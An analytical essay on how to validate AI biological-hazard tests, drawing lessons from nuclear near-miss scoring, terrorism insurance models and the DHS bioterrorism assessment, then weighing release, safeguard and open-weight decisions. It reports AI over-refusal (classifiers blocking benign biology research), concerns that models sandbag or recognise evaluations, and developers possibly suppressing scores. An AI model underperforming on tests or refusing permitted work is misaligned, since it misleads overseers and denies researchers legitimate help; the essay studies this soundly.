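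Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021) argue in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* that calculated core damage frequencies are too low because the calculations can't account for how whatever starts an accident may also weaken the protections against it. At Fukushima, for example, the earthquake cut off power from the grid, and the tsunami it caused flooded most of the backup generators. They also argue that a plant's propensity for core damage can't be observed directly, which leaves nuclear engineers in much the same position as people who write AI hazard tests.

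### Scoring accidents that nearly happened

The Lewis committee recommended in 1978 that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) analyse near misses with the same methods as the Reactor Safety Study. After the accident at Three Mile Island the following year, the NRC set up a programme to do so. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how it works. Federal rules require plants to report certain failures. Reviewers screen out about 85% of the reports, and analysts run the rest through a model of the plant. They take the failures that occurred as given and calculate the probability that further failures would have led to core damage. If equipment was broken but no accident sequence began, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. An event is generally a precursor if the result is at least one in a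 million, and a "significant" precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

In 1975, an engineer at the Browns Ferry plant used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that disabled all of one reactor's emergency cooling. Analysts put the probability of core damage at 40%. In September 1977, a pressure relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant opened nine times and then stuck open. Analysts put the probability of core damage in that incident at 0.1%. Eighteen months later, a valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island, and the core partly melted.

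The list of significant precursors can be used to compare the predicted and actual numbers of core damage accidents, though its compilers do not report this comparison. The list contains 57 events from 1969 to 2002, excluding Three Mile Island because that event ended in core damage. The modeled probabilities of core damage for the 57 events add up to about 1.06 expected accidents, and American commercial plants had one in that period, Three Mile Island.

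The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. One observed accident is compatible with any expected number from about 0.03 to 5.6, so the check would have revealed a hundredfold error but could easily have missed a threefold one. Two events, the Browns Ferry fire and the 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco, account for 0.7 of the 1.06. The NRC also acknowledges that the simple calculations it used until 1992 may have overestimated some risks. Because the programme began after Three Mile Island, its analysts already knew what such faults could lead to when they scored the early events.

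Precursors are more useful for comparing periods. The 41 events before 1980 contribute about 1.0 to the total, and the 16 since then only 0.06. The NRC lists no significant precursor after 2002, and its report to Congress for fiscal 2025 includes no power-plant event that met its criteria for an abnormal occurrence. Changes in the method can't easily explain such a steep decline, although the NRC treats the data as only one input to a judgment about safety.

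A count of near misses can still mislead. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) records 165 event reports and ten precursors for 2024. The decade from 2015 had 74 precursors, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began, but two of them account for about 65% of the total risk. The number of precursors could halve without reducing the risk much if the two worst still occurred. Wheatley and colleagues found a similar pattern in the costs of actual accidents. The median cost fell by a factor of about 3.5 after Three Mile Island, but very large losses became relatively more common, and Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60% of all the damage since 1946.

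### How insurers model terrorism

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, firms that sold hurricane and earthquake models to insurers built similar ones for terrorism. Each model lists possible targets and weapons, from car bombs to biological agents. Terrorism experts estimate how often attacks will happen and how likely each weapon is to be used against each target. For each pairing of target and weapon, the model calculates the damage and compares it with the insurer's policies in the area.

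Suppose that a large bomb outside a particular office block would cost an insurer $3 billion and that the experts expect one such attack in 200 years. The average loss is

$\$3\text{ billion} / 200 = \$15\text{ million a year}$

Engineers can check much of the $3 billion estimate by comparing the predicted blast with test explosions, industrial accidents and earlier bombings, since the physics is the same whoever sets off the bomb. The insurer also knows what it has insured nearby. But nobody can check the 200-year interval this way, because such an attack may never have happened to such a building. The average annual loss would be $1.5 million if the true interval were 2,000 years and $150 million if it were 20.

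An insurer can therefore make some decisions from the size of the loss alone. Without knowing how likely a bombing is, it can limit how much property it covers within a few streets of a landmark so that one bomb could not bankrupt it. Pricing a policy is harder because the price depends on how often attacks happen.

The loss estimate is much less reliable for a biological attack than for a bomb. It depends on how the disease would spread, how soon doctors would recognise it and how people would react, and engineers have no equivalent of a test explosion. Natural outbreaks provide some evidence, but a deliberate release could start in many places at once.

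### The Academies' case against the government's model

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a bioterrorism risk assessment to guide spending on defences. It ranked 28 agents, one of them engineered, by risk. The model used a very large event tree that ran from a terrorist's decision to attack to the casualties. Dozens of weapons experts supplied probabilities for steps such as choosing a target and acquiring a pathogen, and models of disease spread estimated the consequences.

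DHS asked the National Research Council, the working arm of the US National Academies, to review the method. The council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found mathematical mistakes, needlessly complicated models with far more detail than the data could support, and basic problems with how the assessment represented terrorists. In a shorter article, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), five members of the review committee wrote that nobody had enough clinical data to fill in the disease models for any agent on the list, not even anthrax, so the results gave an illusion of precision. The committee unanimously judged the assessment unsuitable for managing risk.

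Its main objection was that the model treated terrorists' choices like equipment failures. Terrorists watch the defences and choose accordingly, so a probability that was right before a new defence may be wrong after it. Parnell and colleagues imagine experts using the same method before September 2001. The experts would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda's choosing the World Trade Center as a target and aircraft as a weapon, multiplied them, and dismissed the risk as insignificant. This example is less convincing, because a risk model adds up all the scenarios, and the total can be large even if each one is improbable.

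In a hypothetical example, terrorists aim 70 of every 100 attacks at target A and 30 at target B, and half of all attacks succeed. The government then protects A so well that only 10% of attacks there succeed.

| What terrorists do after A is protected | Successful attacks per 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes (the model's assumption) | 22 |
| Half of those who would have attacked A switch to B | 36 |
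| All of them switch to B | 50 |

Without the new defence, 50 attacks would have succeeded. An analyst who assumes that the probability of attack on each target stays fixed would report that the defence cuts successful attacks by more than half. But it may not have reduced them at all, because attackers can switch to other targets. Earthquake models don't have this problem, because strengthening buildings in one town doesn't make an earthquake more likely in another.

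Parnell and colleagues want the terrorist's choice to be an output of the model instead of an input. They describe three ways to do this: a decision tree in which both sides make choices; a model in which the defender invests, the attacker responds and the defender reacts; and a model based on game theory. In each, the analyst specifies what the terrorists want, and the model finds the attack that best achieves it.

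### The department's reply

In a long rebuttal of the draft report, DHS (2008) said that its experts had already considered terrorists' aims and intelligence when they gave their probabilities, and that a committee member had defended this at a meeting as a possible approach. DHS accepted only one of the mathematical errors the committee alleged, and said that it had no effect on the results. It attached a letter and a poll of specialists by the risk analysts Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt to support its view that experts disagree about whether event trees suit terrorism. It also noted that a simpler analysis, run alongside the main one, confirmed 75% to 80% of the rankings. That agreement is weak support, because two analyses by the same department could easily share the same mistaken assumptions.

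The department's best argument is that the alternative models, in which terrorists choose the most harmful attack, assume that terrorists know which attack that is. The US government could not always predict the consequences of attacks, even with a decade of sophisticated modelling. Terrorists' choices depend on which attack they believe would work best, and there is even less data on those beliefs. Aum Shinrikyo's failed biological releases suggest that it was not choosing the most effective weapon. In the example above, the true result probably lies somewhere between 22 and 50, because some terrorists would notice the new defence and some would not.

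The committee's interim report was much more favorable, calling the method "adequate but incomplete". In that report, the National Academies state that the committee did not receive the assessment in time, whereas DHS says it gave two leading members access months earlier. Either way, reading the assessment in detail changed the committee's verdict, which is a reason for outside reviewers to insist on seeing a model's workings and not just a briefing about it.

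Neither side could point to a series of attacks that its preferred model had predicted. The debate continued after 2008. Righetti notes that two researchers who studied nuclear terrorism with similar models reached vastly different conclusions. He draws on the literature to recommend keeping such models simple, discussing the threat in words as well as numbers, and including experts who represent the range of opinion. Simple models at least make it easier to see which guess produced the result.

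### Which checks could work for AI hazard tests

Stating forecasts in advance is the easiest of these practices to apply to AI hazard tests. California's earthquake modellers use a shared format and an agreed scoring rule, so they can compare forecasts without knowing how each other's models work. People who write hazard tests could score their predictions about the next laboratory trial in the same way. They would learn most from tasks that many people finish, just as earthquake modellers learn most from moderate earthquakes. Extrapolating from a trial to an attack is harder because there is no equivalent of the Gutenberg–Richter law.

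AI evaluators could also study near misses, but with fewer calculations than nuclear analysts use. Nuclear analysts can estimate how likely a near miss was to become a serious accident because they know the plant's design and have counted how often its parts fail. Nobody has the data to calculate how likely a biological plot was to kill many people if police had not interrupted it. Evaluators could still record how many barriers the plotters had left to pass and what AI had contributed to passing the others. The American programme also depends on compulsory reporting, whereas AI companies decide which cases of suspected misuse to publish.

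AI evaluators already commonly test parts of a threat model separately, using written questions and laboratory trials. The Le Teil study argues that Europe's earthquake models also need to be tested as a whole, even though their components have already passed their own tests. The concern is again that the parts may depend on each other. If 10% of novices can do the laboratory work and 10% can get the materials, 1% can do both if the two abilities are unrelated, but as many as 10% can if the same people have both abilities. A capable AI model might help with both steps, much as the flood in the earlier example disabled both generators. Trials in which the same participants plan, order and carry out a harmless project would give some evidence about this dependence.

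Pooling works less well for AI than for earthquakes or reactors. Hundreds of reactors share similar parts and run for decades, so a year of operation at one plant provides evidence about another. The same few people might use any of a hundred AI models, so those models don't provide a hundred independent chances to observe an attack. Developers also replace the models within months. Pooling makes more sense for trial participants, or for cyber attacks, which are frequent enough to sort by method. AI also has no good counterpart to the balanced rocks. A rock is informative because the faults beneath it have behaved in much the same way for thousands of years, whereas both AI and its users have changed within four years.

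Any relation evaluators find between scores and harm could also stop holding once people act on it. If developers restrict help with the agents their tests cover, some attackers may turn to other agents, open-weight models or explosives. The scores would then track the risk from attacks that developers had already made harder, and the tests would need new questions about the attacks that replaced them.

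## Whether release decisions need validated tests

Nobody has shown that any AI hazard test predicts attacks, but developers still have to decide whether to release each new model as it is, add safeguards or hold it back. Waiting for validated tests is in effect a decision too, because the model is either available in the meantime or not. How strong the evidence must be depends on how the developer plans to use the test score.

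### Ruling out danger, adding safeguards and blocking release

A developer that takes a low score as proof of safety needs a test on which dangerous models rarely score low. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) puts this more strictly, requiring that success at the proxy task be necessary for success at the dangerous one. A low score is weak evidence of safety if the model could help an attacker in a way the test doesn't cover.

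Suppose 10% of new models are dangerous, and 5% of the dangerous models and 80% of the harmless ones score low. A low score then reduces the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 0.7%. But if testers draw out models' abilities so poorly that 40% of dangerous models score low, the chance falls only to about 5%. Righetti, in his post for METR, points out that companies could rely on biology tests to help rule out risk only while models did worse than experts. Leading models now beat the experts on most of those tests, so developers mainly try to rule out higher levels of danger, such as the design of new weapons.

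Much weaker evidence can justify safeguards. If the alarm turns out to be false, the developer will have spent money and frustrated some scientists, but it can relax the safeguards later. The score only has to show that danger is likely enough to justify the expense and frustration.

Blocking a release gives up all of the model's benefits, so a developer needs evidence that the model would add serious risk even with the best available safeguards. High scores on written tests are weak evidence of that, since novices using a model often perform worse than the model does alone. Trials showing large uplift, together with tests of the safeguards, would be better evidence.

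Safeguards are easier to test than danger because testers don't need a theory of how attacks succeed to see whether a model refuses. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that an early version of the OpenAI model, with its classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening, though versions with full production safeguards refused throughout. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request in the test.

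### When safeguards are worth their cost

Let $p$ be the yearly probability of a catastrophe that the model would add without safeguards, $e$ the share of that risk that safeguards remove, $H$ the harm if the catastrophe happens, and $C$ the yearly cost of the safeguards. They are worthwhile when

$p \times e \times H > C$

Suppose an epidemic would do $1 trillion of harm, and safeguards would remove half of the added risk but cost $0.5 billion a year, including lost research. Holding the model back would remove all of the added risk but give up benefits worth $5 billion a year. The table compares both options with releasing the model without safeguards.

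| Added risk per year | Harm that safeguards avert | Net gain from safeguards | Net gain from holding the model back | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | $0.15 billion | −$0.35 billion | −$4.7 billion | Release without safeguards |
| 0.1% | $0.5 billion | 0 | −$4 billion | Safeguards just break even |
| 0.3% | $1.5 billion | +$1 billion | −$2 billion | Add safeguards |
| 1% | $5 billion | +$4.5 billion | +$5 billion | Hold the model back |

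Across the tenfold range from 0.03% to 0.3%, the best choice changes from no safeguards to safeguards. Holding the model back is best only above 0.9%. These inputs are invented, and if an epidemic would be ten times as bad, all the thresholds would be a tenth as high. The calculation counts harm to everyone. A developer that counted only its own losses would add too few safeguards, because it would pay for them but bear little of the damage from an epidemic.

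### When more validation is worth its price

Suppose the developer thinks 0.03% and 0.3% are equally likely. The average is 0.165%, so safeguards are worthwhile. If the developer learned that the true figure was 0.03%, it would drop the safeguards and save $350 million a year. There is a 50% chance of that, so learning the true figure is worth $175 million a year, about 90 times what the Active Site laboratory trial cost.

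A real trial would be less certain. If it identified the right figure 80% of the time, a reassuring result would lower the average risk to 0.084%. The developer would then drop the safeguards, and the trial would be worth about $40 million a year. If it were right only 70% of the time, a reassuring result would leave the average at 0.111%, still above the break-even point. The developer would keep the safeguards whatever the result, so the trial would be worth nothing for this decision. To be useful, the trial would have to be right at least about 74% of the time. A trial of novices might not be that accurate, because much of the uncertainty is about how many people would attempt an attack, which such a trial does not measure.

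Whether uncertainty about the risk affects the decision also depends on where the range of plausible values falls. With these costs, safeguards are the best choice at any risk between 0.1% and 0.9%. If everyone agreed that the risk was in that range, a more precise estimate would not change the decision, despite the ninefold uncertainty.

Waiting for the trial is much more expensive than running it. Holding the model back for eight weeks instead of releasing it with safeguards would cost about $570 million, even after allowing for the risk avoided. That is over three times what perfect information would save in a year. In this example, the developer should release the model with safeguards and run the trial at the same time.

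### The case for evidence first

Peppin and colleagues argue that a claim as serious as AI enabling a biological attack needs equally strong evidence. They recommend that policy focus on developing accurate threat models and testing them rigorously, and that governments not rely on or mandate assessments that lack a sound theory or method. They also recommend that researchers study the whole chain from an idea to the release of a biological agent, including access to materials and laboratories, instead of only the information models can provide. Otherwise, a government could spend years regulating AI based on test scores unrelated to what stops attackers.

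Later laboratory evidence partly supports this view. Peppin and colleagues were writing about the models of 2024, and the Active Site trial found no significant uplift for novices even with models from mid-2025. Blocking the release of those models because of their virology scores would have meant giving up a great deal, apparently for little benefit, at least with respect to novices.

The case for requiring strong evidence is weaker when the proposed action costs little. In the example above, an added risk of 0.1% a year is enough to justify safeguards, and no experiment could establish such a small risk of a catastrophe. A developer that waited for proof would in practice never act before an attack. Peppin and colleagues don't demand proof before any action, since they call dismissing the potential risk "irresponsible". Their standard suits decisions to block a model or to write a particular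 test into law better than decisions about safeguards.

Their recommendation to focus on models developed specifically for biology, instead of all general-purpose models, is also outdated. OpenAI's biology model of October 2026, GPT-Rosalind-6, uses the same weights as the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra, with no further training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). OpenAI changed only what the model will answer and who can use it.

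### The case for acting before validation

In his SecureBio post, Götting argues that wrongly clearing a dangerous model does far more harm than wrongly restricting a harmless one. He thinks society must accept more uncertainty here than in drug approval, where missing a danger does limited harm. In his view, tests are the best readily available evidence, and those who dismiss them altogether are asking for better evidence than the field's budgets and release schedules allow. Waiting also has a downside, which he says critics rarely consider.

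The worked example supports him on safeguards, since the harm they avert covers their cost even at a risk far below what anyone could prove. But the decision depends on the probability of an epidemic as well as the difference in costs. A missed epidemic would cost 2,000 times as much as a year of unnecessary safeguards, yet at an added risk of 0.03%, the safeguards would cost more than twice the harm they avert.

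False alarms are also a bigger problem than they first appear. Anthropic's June launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), says the model's safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests but trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. That average includes people who never ask about biology. The rate is much higher for biologists, because Fable's classifiers still block most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

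Anthropic has since cut these blocks repeatedly. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports a reduction of about 85% in August, with dual-use fields such as virology and toxicology still blocked. In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 40% fewer biology blocks than its predecessor, and Anthropic claimed the safeguards were as robust as before, according to Help Net Security. If so, many of the earlier blocks hindered science without making anyone safer.

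Outsiders can now follow these changes. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of benign biology prompts to 57% in early November. Some of those prompts are deliberately close to the boundary, so ordinary biologists probably meet fewer refusals than these figures suggest. But some of the blocked work could lead to vaccines and treatments, so false alarms can also lead to deaths. Anthropic and OpenAI reduce this harm by offering more permissive models to approved organisations, though a small laboratory may find it hard to get approval.

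Acting on test scores also gives developers a reason to want low ones. Götting warns that a company could suppress a model's performance on a dangerous-capability test while the model's actual ability kept growing. Evaluators who rely on unvalidated tests therefore need to keep checking that a fall in scores reflects a real drop in ability.

### The case for declaring the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want regulation to require developers to list and justify the assumptions behind each safety claim. For an existing model, the developer would have to argue that it has considered every relevant threat, that its proxy tasks are good measures of the dangerous ones, and that its testers have adequately drawn out the model's abilities. Outside experts would review the arguments. Barnett and Thiergart would still run tests whose assumptions nobody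 can justify, but would not let a developer cite the results as evidence of safety.

The proposal lets readers see which part of an argument is weak without first settling whether the test is valid. Two experts who disagree about tacit knowledge could still agree that a developer's case depends on it. The proposal is also partly practical. Testers can better justify their elicitation if they have an advantage over attackers, such as access to a model without safety training. SecureBio had this advantage with GPT-6.2 Astra because OpenAI supplied an unreleased version with its biological safeguards removed.

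The enforcement rule is more controversial. For high-risk systems, Barnett and Thiergart would halt development unless reviewers judge that the assumptions hold with very high probability, and they think many of the assumptions can't currently be well justified. Applied strictly, the rule would stop much development regardless of the test results. In the worked example, holding back even a single model is best only if that model adds a risk of more than 0.9% a year. Barnett and Thiergart are also concerned with AI systems that escape human control, and someone who expects much greater harm from that would set a much lower threshold. The list of assumptions and the outside review would be useful even to people who reject the halt.

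### The case for regular trials

A rigorous trial can take many weeks, but companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. In a proposal for METR, Righetti therefore suggests running in-depth trials perhaps twice a year and using the results to validate the quick tests that developers run on every model in between. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so adding another model is easy once the participants are in place.

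SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, delivered preliminary findings four days later and finished on 13 November, four days before the public release. That schedule leaves time for quick tests but not for an eight-week trial. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, so a trial run every six months would always include some models that had already been succeeded by newer ones. Such a trial could still show whether novices achieve more with a model that scores higher, particularly if the organisers randomly assigned participants to a weaker or a stronger model.

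Righetti limits the proposal to releases that the developer can largely reverse. If a trial finds that a closed model is more dangerous than the tests suggested, the developer can tighten its safeguards, and he thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. In the worked example, six months at the higher risk, with safeguards on, carries a 0.075% chance of catastrophe. Tightening the safeguards stops further help, but it can't erase what a user has already learned or undo an attack that happened before the results came in.

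Righetti also wants companies to build safeguards before any trial shows a need for them. Good classifiers take months to develop, and early use lets developers find and reduce false alarms. Despite his emphasis on trials, he and Götting disagree little about what to do now. Righetti is more specific about how a developer would later find out that it had been too cautious or not cautious enough.

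### Models that nobody can recall

Releasing a model's weights differs from other kinds of release because the developer cannot withdraw them if a later trial shows that the model is dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart add that evaluators lose their advantage over attackers, who are in essentially the same position once they have the weights.

Suppose that opening the weights would bring $5 billion more benefit over five years than a closed release with safeguards. The safeguards would halve the added risk, but users can remove them once the weights are open, so the full added risk would return for all five years. At a yearly risk of 0.03%, the expected extra harm is $0.75 billion, and at 0.3% it is $7.5 billion. If the two risk levels are equally likely, the average is about $4.1 billion, which is less than the extra benefit, so a developer that had to decide at once would open the weights.

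A trial that pointed to the right figure 80% of the time would be worth about $575 million here, because an alarming result would persuade the developer to keep the weights closed. An eight-week delay would cost about $150 million in lost benefits, so it is better to wait for the trial before releasing open weights. For the closed model, it was better to release first and run the trial afterwards, because the developer could still correct a mistake.

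This calculation reduces the advantages of open weights to one number. Scientists can use open-weight models without refusals or vetting, and outsiders can study them. Releasing one also adds less risk if a similar model is already available, which was part of OpenAI's reasoning when it compared gpt-oss with rival open models. But if every developer reasons this way, each release may add little risk over the last one while the total grows substantially. Developers should also ask how much available models have changed since someone last checked their effects on people.

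### Precautionary designations in 2025 and 2026

Developers have mostly acted before their tests were validated. Anthropic and OpenAI added protections in 2025 because they could not rule out danger, and OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent had reached the relevant level.

By September 2026 Anthropic's wording was more definite. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model has reached CB-1, the level at which it could "meaningfully help" someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model falls short of CB-2, which concerns replacing the rare experts needed for new weapons. No laboratory trial of 2026 models has been published, so the CB-1 claim still seems to depend heavily on tests and expert judgment. These are enough to justify safeguards, but the claim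 is stronger than the public evidence about novices supports.

Neither company treats these levels as a reason to hold a model back entirely. Anthropic offers the same underlying model in two forms, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that strong safeguards allow it to make Fable available to all users. OpenAI likewise released GPT-6.2 in November at its High level for biology and at Critical, its highest level, for cyber security. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI conceded that its tighter cyber restrictions limit some legitimate research and make the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

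OpenAI's results for GPT-Rosalind-6 show that the scoring rule can determine whether a model crosses a capability threshold. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, GPT-Rosalind-6 answered 78.3% of questions correctly and GPT-6 Astra answered 63.3%, although the two have the same weights. Much of the gap probably comes from refusals, since Astra declined 29.2% of the questions and GPT-Rosalind-6 declined 9.4%. Both scores are below 80%, OpenAI's indicative threshold for High capability. Infobae reports that OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct, to allow for knowledge that safety training may hide. GPT-Rosalind-6 gets 85.0% under that rule, which is above the threshold.

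Counting refusals as correct is a sensible precaution if a low score would be used to rule out danger, because a model may refuse questions it could answer. With refusals counted this way, GPT-Rosalind-6 passed the High thresholds on three of four tests. OpenAI cautions that the tests measure specific capabilities and do not fully examine the model's potential for biological harm.

### Whether the results support the conclusions

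Critics complained in 2025 that developers published scores without explaining why those scores showed that a model was safe. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has since made a similar complaint in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 has not reached CB-2, but asks what higher number would have changed the company's mind. He describes the process as gathering a lot of data and then deciding by feel, although he thinks this usually produces good decisions.

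The results he quotes show why the question is hard to answer. Teams used Mythos 5.2 on demanding biology exercises. No team's report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which is reassuring. But graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. A reader can't tell whether a feasibility score of 5, or a saving of 30 days, would have crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an update to the company's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The change may be an improvement, but outsiders can't apply the threshold, so moving it makes it harder for them to compare one model's result with the next.

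OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests it uses to assess High biological capability from those it uses for Critical and those that are only informative. Some of the newer tests still have only a brief rationale. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's rationale for one that asks models to invent methods in computational biology. OpenAI says that scientific creativity could open up threatening lines of research that are hard to anticipate, and calls performance on the test a "useful proxy". It labels the test exploratory, which is appropriate because nobody has checked whether models that do well on it are more useful to an attacker.

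A low score may also mislead if the model knows that it is being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz reports that scores on the High-level biology tests fell slightly, and he worries about deliberate underperformance. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. This doesn't show that it held back on biology, and SecureBio also found mixed changes and no clear jump in ability. But it weakens the case for using low scores to rule out dangerous capabilities, though this matters much less for a developer that has already decided to apply safeguards.

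### What the law asks of a test

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to a legal standard for test validity. Companies that sign the voluntary code commit to evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The code defines external validity, roughly, as how well the results stand in for a model's behaviour outside the test environment. A test could meet that standard by showing how a model will help its users, without anyone knowing whether such help leads to attacks. Signatories also commit to going ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable, but they set the criteria themselves.

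California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also from 2025, relies on disclosure instead. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and decide whether a model has reached their thresholds, and they must summarise their assessments when they release a new model. The Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it sets no standard for how valid a test must be. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. A developer could therefore rely on a weak test and still comply, as long as it described the test honestly. Legislators could strengthen such laws by requiring developers to list their assumptions, as Barnett and Thiergart propose, without deciding in advance which tests are valid.
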